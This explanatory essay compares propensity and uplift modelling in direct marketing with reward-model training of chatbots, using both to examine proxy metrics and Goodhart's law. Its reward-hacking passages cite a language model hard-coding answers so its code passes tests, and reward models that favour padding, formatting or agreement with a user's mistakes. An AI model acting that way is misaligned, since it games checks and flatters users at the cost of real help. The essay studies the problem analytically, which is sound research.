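# Propensity models in database marketing and reward hacking in AI training: what optimising for response rates shows about proxy metrics

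## How customers are scored for a mailing and how language models are trained on preferences

Database marketing uses a firm's customer records to decide who should receive an offer by post, telephone or email. Its main tool is the propensity model, or response model, a statistical model fitted to customer histories that predicts how likely each customer is to respond. (This is different from the propensity score used in causal statistics.) The firm contacts the customers with the highest predictions and judges the campaign largely by its response rate, the share of people contacted who do what the campaign asks, such as buy, click or donate.

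Companies that build AI chatbots follow a similar procedure. They ask people to compare a language model's answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers receive high scores from the reward model.

Database marketers and AI developers both optimise a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of their true goal. A catalogue firm wants added profit over many years but counts orders over a few weeks. A chatbot developer wants answers that benefit the user but records which of two answers a rater preferred. Marketers have been doing this for longer. Radcliffe and Surry (2011), in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, trace the statistical modelling of customers back to credit scoring in the early 1950s. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human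 Feedback*, dates the start of training language models on human preferences to 2019. How much AI developers can learn from marketers' decades of optimising response rates depends on how closely the two procedures correspond, so this section describes both.

### From customer records to a mailing list

*Data Mining for Target Marketing* (Levin and Zahavi, 2010) describes the usual sequence for a new product. The firm defines its universe, for example everyone who has bought something in the last three years. It mails the offer to a sample of them and waits for orders. An analyst splits this test audience in two, fits a propensity model to one part and checks its predictions on the other. If the predictions are accurate enough, the analyst uses the model to score everyone else in the universe, and the firm applies an economic rule to choose who gets the offer. If the firm has sold the product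 before, it uses the results of the last campaign instead of a test mailing.

The best predictors are usually facts about past purchases, which marketers group into recency, frequency and monetary value. Recency is the time since the last purchase, frequency is the number of earlier purchases or the share of earlier mailings the customer answered, and monetary value is the amount spent. IBM's manual for its direct marketing software ranks them in that order of importance. With durable goods, however, Levin and Zahavi point out that a recent purchase can make another less likely, since someone who bought a refrigerator last month is a poor prospect for a second one. Many firms only sorted customers by these variables. In a survey of 228 Dutch database marketing companies, *The commercial use of segmentation and predictive modeling techniques for database marketing* (2002) found that managers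 tended to rely on intuition, on recency, frequency and monetary value, and on simple cross-tabulation.

A firm that does fit a model most often uses logistic regression. The analyst supposes that each customer would get some unobserved utility from buying. That utility is a weighted sum of the customer's recorded characteristics, written β′x, plus a random disturbance, and the customer buys when the total is above zero. If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a purchase is

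P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β′x)).

The analyst chooses the weights β by maximum likelihood, meaning the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A weighted sum of zero gives a response probability of 50%. In practice, the sums are far below zero because most people ignore most mailings. A sum of −4.37 gives a probability of 1.25%.

Because responses are so rare, analysts sort the list by each person's predicted probability of responding and mail from the top, rather than using a yes-or-no prediction for each person. *Mining Customer Value*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, uses 191,779 records from a 1997 fundraising mailing by Paralyzed Veterans of America, to which about 5% of recipients responded. A model that predicts "no gift" for everyone is right about 95% of the time on these data, but it identifies nobody to mail and so raises no money. Ranked lists are instead judged by lift.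 If the best-scoring 5% of a list contains 30% of all responders, the model has a lift of 6 at that depth, meaning that this group contains six times as many responders as a random sample of the same size would be expected to contain.

A gains chart plots this for every depth. The horizontal axis gives the share of the list that the firm mails, best scores first, and the vertical axis gives the share of all responders whom it reaches. Random mailing traces the diagonal, and a useful model bends the curve towards the upper left corner. Levin and Zahavi give an example with 7,077 customers and 113 buyers:

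| Share of list mailed | Buyers reached | Share of all buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 30 | 27% | $9,168 |
| Top 30% | 64 | 57% | $17,104 |
| Top 50% | 84 | 74% | $19,440 |
| Top 70% | 97 | 86% | $18,976 |
| Everyone | 113 | 100% | $16,892 |

The highest-scoring tenth of the list had 30 buyers and the lowest-scoring tenth had 5. Profit peaks halfway down the list because mailings past that point cost more than the resulting orders bring in.

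To find that point in advance, the firm compares the cost of a mailing with its expected return. Let c be the cost of one mailing, R the profit from one order, p the predicted probability of an order, and M the minimum rate of return that management demands. A mailing returns pR on average, so its rate of return is pR/c − 1, and the firm should mail when this is at least M. Rearranged, the rule is

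p ≥ c(M + 1) / R.

Suppose a mailing costs $0.50, an order brings a margin of $40, and the firm asks only to break even, so that M = 0. The cut-off is then 0.50/40 = 0.0125, and the firm should mail anyone whose predicted response rate exceeds 1.25%. Mailing 10,000 customers at exactly that rate would cost $5,000 and bring in about 125 orders, worth $5,000 in margin. Requiring a 20% return raises the cut-off to 1.5%. The profits in the table above fit a cost of $4 and a profit of $400 per order, which puts break-even at 1%. *Optimal Selection for Direct Mail* (Bult and Wansbeek, 1995) sets out the general principle that a firm should keep adding households until the marginal cost of a mailing equals its marginal return.

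The arithmetic works only if p is a real probability. Some models only rank customers, so a higher score means a better prospect but the number itself has no fixed meaning. A firm with such a model cannot calculate a cut-off, so according to Levin and Zahavi, someone makes an executive decision to mail, say, the top 40% of the list.

In a conventional propensity model, p is the probability that a customer buys if mailed. Some customers who buy after a mailing would have bought without it, so p does not measure the incremental effect, which is how much the mailing changes the probability of a purchase.

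### What a customer is worth

The break-even rule above counts only one order. It judges success by the response to the current mailing, which van der Scheer (1998), in *Quantitative approaches for profit maximization in direct marketing*, calls a short-term criterion. This suits a seller of encyclopedias, whose customers buy once, though even they may come back for related products. Yet *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, by Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, describes the actual practice of mail-order firms as invariably short-sighted, because they sent each catalogue to the people most likely to order from it.

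The longer-term measure is lifetime value, the discounted profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship. Malthouse (2013), in *Segmentation and Lifetime Value Models Using SAS*, derives a simple formula for it. Let m be the margin per period, r the share of customers who stay from one period to the next, and d the discount rate. The firm receives the first margin at once. After t periods the customer is still there with probability r to the power t, and a margin received then is worth m/(1 + d) to the power t today. Adding up all periods gives a geometric series in which each term is r/(1 + d) times the one before, and its sum is

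lifetime value = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r).

With a yearly margin of $40, a discount rate of 10% and a retention rate of 70%, this comes to 40 × 1.10 / 0.40 = $110. The firm has already received $40 of that, and the other $70 is a forecast.

The choice between the two measures changes who gets a letter. If a first order brings in a new customer who behaves as the formula assumes, the firm can weigh $110 against the $0.50 it spends on each letter, and the cut-off drops from 1.25% to about 0.45%. Many people whom the one-order rule would exclude are then worth mailing.

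Lifetime value is closer than response to what the firm wants, but it is still a proxy and rests on strong assumptions. The formula assumes that the retention rate is the same for every customer and every period, and that the margin does not depend on when the customer leaves. The result is also sensitive to the retention rate, so a small error in estimating retention can cause a large error in value. In the example, raising r from 70% to 80% increases the value from $110 to $147. The effect is larger when customers are more loyal. For an internet provider with a monthly margin of $25, Malthouse calculates that increasing monthly retention from 90% to 95% raises the value of a customer from $230 to $421.

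### From human judgements to a trained chatbot

The corresponding procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model on written examples until it answers questions instead of continuing text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

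The model from the first step is like the customer universe in that it determines which answers can be chosen and how often each one appears.

For the second step a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has an unobserved reward and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

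P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The reward model is itself a language model, modified to return a single number for a prompt and answer. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes, adjusting it until its numbers make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

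This is the same curve, fitted by the same method, as the one used for the mailing list. The marketer's input is a weighted sum of customer characteristics, while the AI developer's is the difference between two rewards. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, and a reward of 3 means nothing alone. A developer can use rewards to predict which of two answers to the same prompt is more likely to be preferred, but not to judge whether either is good enough to give. There is no equivalent of the 1.25% cut-off, so the developer, like the marketing manager who has a ranking without probabilities, must decide by other means how selective to be.

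The third step needs the idea of a policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. A mailing rule is a policy that turns a customer record into a decision to mail or not. A language model is a policy that turns a prompt into text. If developers trained it on reward alone, it could drift towards any text that happened to score well, including text unlike anything the raters had seen. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and look for the policy that maximises

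average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence measures how far a trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started from. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old probability. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping the policy near the training distribution, where the reward model's scores are backed by evidence.

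The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the expression above gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point advantage in reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 1.6 when β = 2 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an equivalent formulation, which fixes a limit on divergence and maximises the average reward within it.

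There is a simpler way to use a reward model that requires no further training of the language model. In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting divergence as

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. They ran the procedure with n as high as 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, each further unit of divergence requires almost three times as many answers.

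Lambert describes the standard form of RLHF as a single-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a score, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Training therefore doesn't account for how an answer affects the user's later questions or later life, much as a catalogue firm's response rate doesn't count next year's orders. Developers can also train over longer conversations, and by 2026 RLHF is only one part of how they finish training a model. Another large part uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Tests are also a proxy, since a program can pass all of them and still not do what its user needs.

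### When the measure becomes the target

The general worry about such procedures is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gao and colleagues give its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A propensity score may separate buyers from non-buyers well in the test data, and a reward score may agree with human raters on ordinary answers, but either may become less reliable once somebody selects hard for high scores.

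Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score on the proxy without serving the true goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a program in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that write fixed answers into their code so that it passes the tests. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for instance, follows a formal definition under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. The distinction is useful because a chatbot can hack its reward in a minority of its answers while its answers as a whole are still getting better.

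Goodhart's law is an adage and does not explain why the agreement breaks down. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four causes:

- Regressional: the score contains noise, so a search for the highest scores also picks out lucky errors.
- Extremal: the score tracked the goal over the ordinary range, and selection has moved into a range where it no longer does.
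- Causal: the score and the goal went together without one producing the other, so raising the score leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: people or programs with aims of their own learn what the measure rewards and arrange to score well on it.

The regressional kind appears even in well-run mailings. In Levin and Zahavi's example, the model predicted 32 buyers in the top tenth of the list and 30 bought, while in the bottom tenth it predicted one and five bought. The first difference could easily be chance, but both are in the expected direction, with the best prospects doing a little worse than their scores and the worst a little better. Such noise makes the marketer's predictions somewhat less accurate but does not make selection harmful. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is independent of the true value and both are normally distributed, a higher proxy score still means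 a higher true value on average, though the increase is smaller than the score suggests. A decline in the true value requires some other cause, or noise with a different distribution.

### How the parts correspond

| | Mailing | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to choose from | The customer list | The outputs the language model could produce |
| Evidence | Who responded to earlier mailings | Which answers people preferred |
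| Proxy | The propensity model's score | The reward model's score |
| Policy | Whom to mail | What text to produce |
| True goal | Campaign profit, including later years | Benefit to the user |

Both kinds of score can go wrong in two ways. The score can mispredict the customer's response or the rater's choice that it was fitted to. That response or choice can also be a poor guide to profit or benefit. More data of the same kind reduces only the first problem. A million more test mailings would improve a firm's estimate of who orders, but would not show who would have ordered without the mailing.

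There is some direct evidence that the middle rows belong together. Aouad and colleagues had a large reward model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and measured how much the large model's score improved when they optimised against the small ones. Their results closely matched a simple calculation in which someone picks from a list of independent, normally distributed values using only noisy comparisons. They conclude that reward optimisation is analogous to this kind of selection task, and a mailing house also picks from a list using an imperfect score. However, they optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the starting model's answers, which both choose among outputs that the starting model already produces. A policy that changes over thousands of training steps might behave differently. The large model also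 stood in for the true goal, so the experiment tests only whether the score predicts the judgement, not whether the judgement reflects any benefit to a user.

The table does not pair the break-even cut-off with the KL penalty, although the pairing looks natural because both limit how far optimisation goes. They apply at opposite ends of the ranking. The cut-off stops a marketer from mailing low-scoring people whose orders will not cover the postage, while the penalty keeps a language model from moving towards answers whose scores are too high to trust. Marketers seldom need protection from high scores, since the top name on the list is a real customer with a real purchase history, and optimisation cannot invent a better one. A language model in training can produce text that nobody has written before, and the reward model will still score it. The table is therefore a hypothesis, to be tested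 one failure at a time against actual campaigns and training runs.

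## Predicting who will respond is not measuring what the mailing changes

A firm pays for a mailing in order to change what customers do, and gains nothing by writing to people who were going to buy anyway. Those people tend to have high propensity scores, because someone who buys often and bought recently is likely to buy again with or without a letter.

### Sure things and persuadables

Stochastic Solutions' *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 white paper from a marketing consultancy, sorts customers by what they would do with the mailing and without it:

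| | Would buy without the mailing | Would not buy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy with the mailing | Sure thing | Persuadable |
| Would not buy with it | Sleeping dog | Lost cause |

Sleeping dogs are customers whom the mailing puts off. Only persuadables repay the cost of a letter.

The incremental effect of a mailing, or uplift, is

uplift = P(buy if mailed) − P(buy if not mailed).

In any group of customers, the probability of buying if mailed is the share of persuadables plus the share of sure things. The probability of buying if not mailed is the share of sure things plus the share of sleeping dogs. Uplift is the difference between the two, so the sure things cancel out, leaving the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. A propensity model estimates only the first probability, so a sure thing counts for as much as a persuadable. When a product has many loyal buyers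 and few waverers, the top of the ranking consists mostly of sure things.

Nobody can observe which type a particular customer is, since the firm either mails that person or doesn't. The firm can estimate the uplift for a group by leaving some members out of the mailing at random and comparing purchase rates, but this gives only the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. An uplift of half a percentage point could mean 0.5% persuadables and no sleeping dogs, or 2.5% persuadables and 2% sleeping dogs.

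Radcliffe and Surry think the name "response model" has helped to hide the problem, because it suggests that the mailing caused the purchase. A firm counts someone as a responder if they buy within, say, six weeks of the mailing, or if they use a coupon that came with it. Even using the coupon doesn't show that the mailing caused the purchase, because a customer who had already decided to buy will still use a discount. The firm has then paid for the letter and given away part of its margin on a sale it would have made anyway.

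### Which segment to mail

Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that a mailing costs $0.50 and an order brings a margin of $40. The firm has two segments of 10,000 customers each. Segment A consists of regular buyers, of whom 10% order if they receive the mailing and 9.5% if they don't. In segment B the rates are 3% and 1%.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with the mailing | 1,000 | 300 |
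| Orders without it | 950 | 100 |
| Extra orders | 50 | 200 |
| Margin on extra orders | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of mailing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | −$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Result per mailing | −$0.30 | +$0.30 |

The propensity model ranks segment A first. If every order counts as a result of the mailing, A seems to bring in $40,000 for $5,000 in postage, and both segments are well above the 1.25% cut-off. The firm should apply the same cut-off to the uplift instead, because a letter pays for itself if it raises the chance of an order by at least 1.25 percentage points. The letter adds 0.5 points in segment A and 2 in segment B.

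A firm that can afford only 10,000 letters and follows the propensity model will therefore lose $3,000 when it could have made $3,000, and its campaign report will show a response rate of 10% instead of 3%. A more accurate propensity model wouldn't help, because this one already predicts the 10% response rate correctly.

A large North American bank had a similar experience, according to Stochastic Solutions. It was selling existing customers a product worth over $1,000 per sale, using letters that cost about $0.50 each. In a first, random mailing, about 1.1% of recipients bought, against 0.9% of the customers left out. That 0.2-point difference was worth about $2 a letter, so even random mailing made money. The bank then fitted a propensity model and mailed the top 30%. The model's gains chart looked good, but recipients bought no more often than similar high scorers the bank had not mailed,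 so nearly all the buyers would have bought anyway.

Radcliffe and Surry describe what appears to be the same campaign and name the bank as US Bank. They add that an uplift model later picked out a different 30% of customers, and that mailing this group produced 90% of the extra sales that mailing everybody did. Both accounts come from people who sell uplift modelling, so they had good reason to pick a striking case, and the white paper's figures were slightly altered for confidentiality. The case also can't show how often propensity models fail this badly.

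### Experiments on customers who might leave

Firms also use propensity models to predict churn, meaning customers leaving for good. They usually make an offer to the customers most likely to leave. Sleeping dogs matter more here, because a call from the company may remind a dissatisfied customer to cancel.

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested a retention campaign with a South American mobile phone company. The experiment covered 64,147 customers who, judging by their past use, would have saved money on a plan with a higher monthly fee and more credit. The researchers randomly assigned 10,058 of them to a control group, which got no call. The company phoned the other 54,089, recommended one of two larger plans, and offered $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months to anyone who switched.

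Over those three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. The standard error of the difference is 0.3 percentage points, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company lost roughly 1,950 more customers than it would have without the campaign.

Only 828 people accepted the offer, about 1.5% of those phoned. Of these, 5.9% left, a slightly smaller share than in the control group. But the responders had selected themselves, and customers who were already thinking of leaving had little reason to sign up for a new plan. An analyst who looked only at responders would have missed this and called the campaign a success.

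Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the damage. The call may have disturbed customers who had stayed out of habit. Of the people who turned the offer down, 8.2% changed plan anyway within three months, compared with 6.5% of the control group, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for who tended to refuse. The call may also have drawn customers' attention to their overspending. The campaign raised churn by 4.6 percentage points among customers whose spending had been falling and by 2.4 points among those whose spending had been rising. Falling use is one of the signs companies use to predict churn, so a firm that phoned only its high-risk customers might have done even more harm per call.

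Unlike that experiment, Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) compared ways of choosing whom to contact. It used data from two other field experiments and concluded that the customers at the highest risk of leaving are not necessarily the best targets. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern mobile company texted some customers an offer of extra credit when they topped up. Ascarza used the results to model how strongly each kind of customer reacted to the offer. Choosing customers by this reaction instead of their risk of leaving lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most at risk increased churn.

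Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, makes clear that these figures come from simulations on the experimental data, not from new campaigns run under each rule. The method is sound because the firms made their offers at random. For any rule, a researcher can compare the customers it would have chosen who received the offer with those it would have chosen who did not.

### Advertising to people who were already coming

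Online advertisers face the same difficulty with clicks. People who search for a product are often about to buy it, so an advertisement they click can get credit for a sale it may not have caused. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments that measured what paid search advertising added at eBay. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. Advertisements on searches for eBay's own brand name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because most people who type a site's name already intend to visit it. On other searches, the advertisements influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the spending went on frequent users who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative.

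An advertiser can't run an experiment for every campaign. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes advertising experiments as costly, slow and noisy, and therefore uses a limited number of them to correct the ordinary counts of sales that follow an advertisement. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer do something similar on a larger scale in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2026). They used 2,226 randomised experiments on Meta's platforms to train a model that predicts a campaign's measured effect from facts available even for campaigns without a control group. On campaigns left out of the training, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra sales per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's standard measure, which credits a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked in the previous seven days.

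Some of this model's inputs would mislead an advertiser who took them as the effect of a campaign. They still carry information about that effect, for instance about how many customers would have bought without the advertisement. The important difference is in what the researchers trained the model to predict. A propensity model is fitted to purchases, while an uplift model can use the same customer records but is fitted to the difference that contact makes.

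*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes extending the approach from campaigns to individuals, by randomly withholding part of every audience so that ordinary marketing keeps producing experimental data. Meta already sells a version for campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an optional setting that optimises advertisements for incremental sales, with an average improvement of 20% among advertisers who tested it. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, the system estimates those sales from thousands of past campaigns, so the advertiser doesn't have to withhold anything. Predicted uplift is therefore also a proxy, closer to the goal than clicks are, because nobody has measured the actual uplift for that campaign.

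### When predicting purchases works as well

Most firms still choose their targets by predicted purchases. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that this is often reasonable. A firm deciding whom to mail needs to know only whether each customer's uplift is above the cut-off, not how large it is. If the cut-off is 1.25 points and the true uplift is 3, an estimate of 6 leads to the right decision, but an estimate of 1 leads to the wrong one even though it is closer to the truth.

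Uplift is also much harder to estimate than a purchase rate. Suppose the firm tests segment A by mailing 10,000 customers and leaving 10,000 alone. It will estimate the purchase rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.3 points. The uplift of 0.5 points will have a standard error of about 0.42 points, because the errors in both purchase rates contribute to it. The estimated uplift could therefore easily come out as zero or as 1 point. To reduce the standard error to half the size of the uplift, the firm would need about 28,000 customers in each group, and an uplift model has to make such estimates for many different kinds of customer.

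In *Causal Classification*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) analyse this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Predicted purchases are a biased guide to uplift, but they vary less from sample to sample than direct estimates of uplift do. If customers who are likely to buy also tend to be the ones an offer influences, targeting on predicted purchases can lead to better decisions.

They tested the idea in their 2021 paper on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown advertisements to a random 85% of 13.98 million users. They trained two decision trees. The first estimated the effect of the advertisement on each user. The second predicted who would buy without seeing any advertisement, and learned only from the 15% of users who had seen none. On the fifth of the data held out for testing, the second model was better at finding people whom the advertisement would influence,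 although it had less than a sixth as much training data.

Whether this works for a particular mailing depends on how the uplift varies with the chance of buying. One simple assumption is that contact adds the same amount, say 0.25, to everyone's weighted sum on the logistic curve from the previous section. That raises a purchase probability of 50% to 56%, but 95% only to 96% and 5% only to 6.3%. The people in the middle gain most because the curve is steepest there.

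In a typical mailing almost everyone is at the low end of the curve. The same push raises 1% to 1.3% and 10% to 12.5%, so it influences the customers most likely to buy the most, and a propensity model ranks them correctly. The example with segments A and B gave the opposite result because it assumed very unequal pushes. Going from 1% to 3% takes a push about twenty times as large as going from 9.5% to 10%. The dispute is therefore largely about how unequal the pushes are in practice. They seem to have been similar enough in the Criteo data for the purchase model to work, but they clearly weren't at the bank.

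Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a case in between. They analysed two experiments with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, in which some students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders increased the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Targeting students with an intermediate chance of applying worked best, as the constant-push assumption would predict, and targeting those most likely to apply also worked well. Targeting those least likely to apply did very badly, though a college with a limited budget might choose them because they seem to need reminders most.

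A model that estimated the reminder's effect on each student directly did better than choosing students at random, but its estimates were noisy. Hybrid models did considerably better. They started from each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and used the experiment to estimate how the effect depended on that chance. The researchers' preferred rule would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding every student while reminding only half of them.

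It can also be hard to tell which uplift model is best. *UpliftBench* (2026) compared standard measures for grading these models and found that, on a well-known dataset, one common measure tracked the accuracy of the estimated effects while another did not. This held in only one of the three families of data with continuous outcomes. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) adds that real marketing data often break the assumptions behind uplift models, for example when one customer's offer influences another customer.

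The defence of purchase prediction seems strong for ordinary sales campaigns and weak for retention. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves say that outcome models have done poorly where contact can have negative effects, although they cite a telecoms company that used a churn model successfully. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) reports two field experiments in which ranking customers by the extra profit from contacting them made retention campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

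The advertising results also give the defence some support. The last-click measure explained the effects of campaigns far less well than the model that Gordon and colleagues trained on experiments, but the gap in decisions was much smaller. The model led to a different decision from the one an experiment would have supported in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for the last-click measure. A firm also needs far less experimental data to check a targeting rule than to train an uplift model, so it can reasonably choose its targets with a propensity model as long as it tests the result against a hold-out group.

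### What reward models give credit for

A reward model can have the same flaw as a propensity model. Fitting it doesn't separate features that make an answer better from features that merely tend to occur in better answers. For example, thorough answers are usually longer than careless ones, so the longer of two answers might win 60% of the time. If the reward model's only input were which answer was longer, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the longer one an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That figure would summarise the comparisons correctly, but it wouldn't show whether adding two paragraphs of padding makes a short answer better.

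A real reward model processes the whole text and could in principle learn to recognise thoroughness. But length is easier to detect, so the model is likely to give length some of the credit. It can give undeserved credit to formatting and agreement in the same way. People who organise their material well often use headings and bullet points. Users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them. A model that has learned these patterns may also give high scores to a badly reasoned answer with neat headings, or to one that agrees with a user's mistake.

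Some raters may also prefer the longer or more agreeable of two equally useful answers. In that case, length or agreeableness does cause approval, and the reward model predicts it correctly, but the user is no better off. Similarly, a discount does cause people to redeem coupons, including people who would have paid the full price.

For a feature of an answer, the equivalent of uplift is the benefit of the answer with the feature minus its benefit without it. Developers can test part of this more easily than marketers can. A firm cannot both mail and not mail the same customer, but a developer can write two versions of an answer with the same content and different lengths, and score both with the reward model. If the padded version scores 0.4 higher, the reward model is rewarding length itself. Finding out whether the extra length helps users is harder, because the developer would have to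 run the same kind of experiment as the marketer, giving the versions to different users at random and comparing how they got on.

### Features that the optimiser can produce

A customer's purchase history is fixed by the time a firm draws up its mailing list. If the propensity model gives a lot of weight to recent purchases, the firm will write to more recent buyers, but the scoring won't turn anybody into a recent buyer. The link between recent and future purchases will probably be much the same at the next campaign. A firm that uses a non-causal predictor therefore mainly risks wasting money. In segment A it can't lose more than the $0.50 it spends on each letter, unless the letters put customers off. The churn experiment shows that contact can do this, but the harm there came from the calls, which didn't make the customers' past records any less informative.

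A language model produces the features on which the reward model scores it. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer and a padded version equally often, and the reward model scores the padded version 0.4 higher. By the formula in the previous section, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the padded version by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 2.2, so of the two versions the model gives the padded one 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 55 and the share is 98%. If even longer answers score higher, training will favour those too.

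This also weakens the evidence behind the score. In the original comparisons, long answers were often long because there was more to say. Once a model has learned to write at length regardless, length no longer indicates that there is more to say, but a reward model fitted to the old comparisons still gives credit for length. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as the causal form of Goodhart's law. Developers can subtract a penalty for such a feature, as Meta did for length when it trained a model to write advertisements, but they have to identify the feature first.

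The same distinction can arise within marketing and within AI. A marketer who controls the size of a discount can increase coupon redemptions without increasing sales. If a developer uses best-of-n selection with a small n, a long answer may well be long for a good reason. The argument for outcome prediction applies reasonably well in that case, because the score only has to rank existing candidates and correlate with benefit among them. If the developer instead trains the language model on the score, the candidates change, and the correlation may not last.

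## Response rate against profit and long-run customer value

Even if a firm counts only the extra orders that a mailing causes, it can still choose the wrong customers, because orders differ in size and some replace orders that the same people would have placed later. A response rate gives a $5 donor the same weight as a $50 donor and leaves out everything that happens after the campaign closes.

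### The 1998 KDD Cup

Paralyzed Veterans of America, whose 1997 appeal was the earlier example of rare responses, supplied the data for the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. According to the KDD Cup's *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998), the charity had more than 13 million donors on file and sent the appeal, with a gift of address labels and note cards, to 3.5 million of them. The contest covered the 191,779 "lapsed" donors in the mailing, who had last given 13 to 24 months earlier. Of these, 5.1% gave again, and their gifts averaged about $15.60. The average letter to a lapsed donor therefore brought in 79 cents and cost 68 cents, leaving a profit of 11 cents.

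The charity had noticed that the people most likely to give often gave the least. Suppose one donor has a 10% chance of giving $5 and another has a 3% chance of giving $50. If a letter costs 68 cents, mailing the first donor brings in 50 cents on average and loses 18 cents, while mailing the second brings in $1.50 and earns 82 cents. A propensity model ranks the first donor higher. If the charity set its cut-off using the average gift, it would mail everyone with at least a 4.4% chance of giving, which includes the first donor but not the second.

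The organisers therefore asked for predictions in dollars. Contestants received 95,412 records, each with 481 fields and the outcome, and had to predict how much each of another 96,367 donors had given. To score an entry, the organisers took everyone whose predicted gift was above $0.68, added up what those people had actually given and subtracted $0.68 per letter, with no separate credit for ranking donors well by likelihood of response.

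The winner, a program called GainSmarts from the company Urban Science, split the prediction into two steps:

expected gift = P(donor gives) × average gift if the donor gives.

The first step is an ordinary propensity model, which can use all 95,412 records. The second can use only the records of the 4,843 people who gave, about a twentieth of the data. A few large gifts can distort it, and the givers may differ from the non-givers to whom the contestant must also apply it.

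KDnuggets (1998), a data-mining newsletter, published the results, of which these are a selection:

| Entry | Letters sent | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (GainSmarts) | 56,330 | $14,712 |
| 2nd (SAS) | 55,838 | $14,662 |
| 3rd (Quadstone) | 57,836 | $13,954 |
| Mailing everyone | 96,367 | $10,560 |
| 17th | 51,477 | $5,683 |
| 20th | 42,270 | $1,706 |
| 21st | 1,551 | −$54 |

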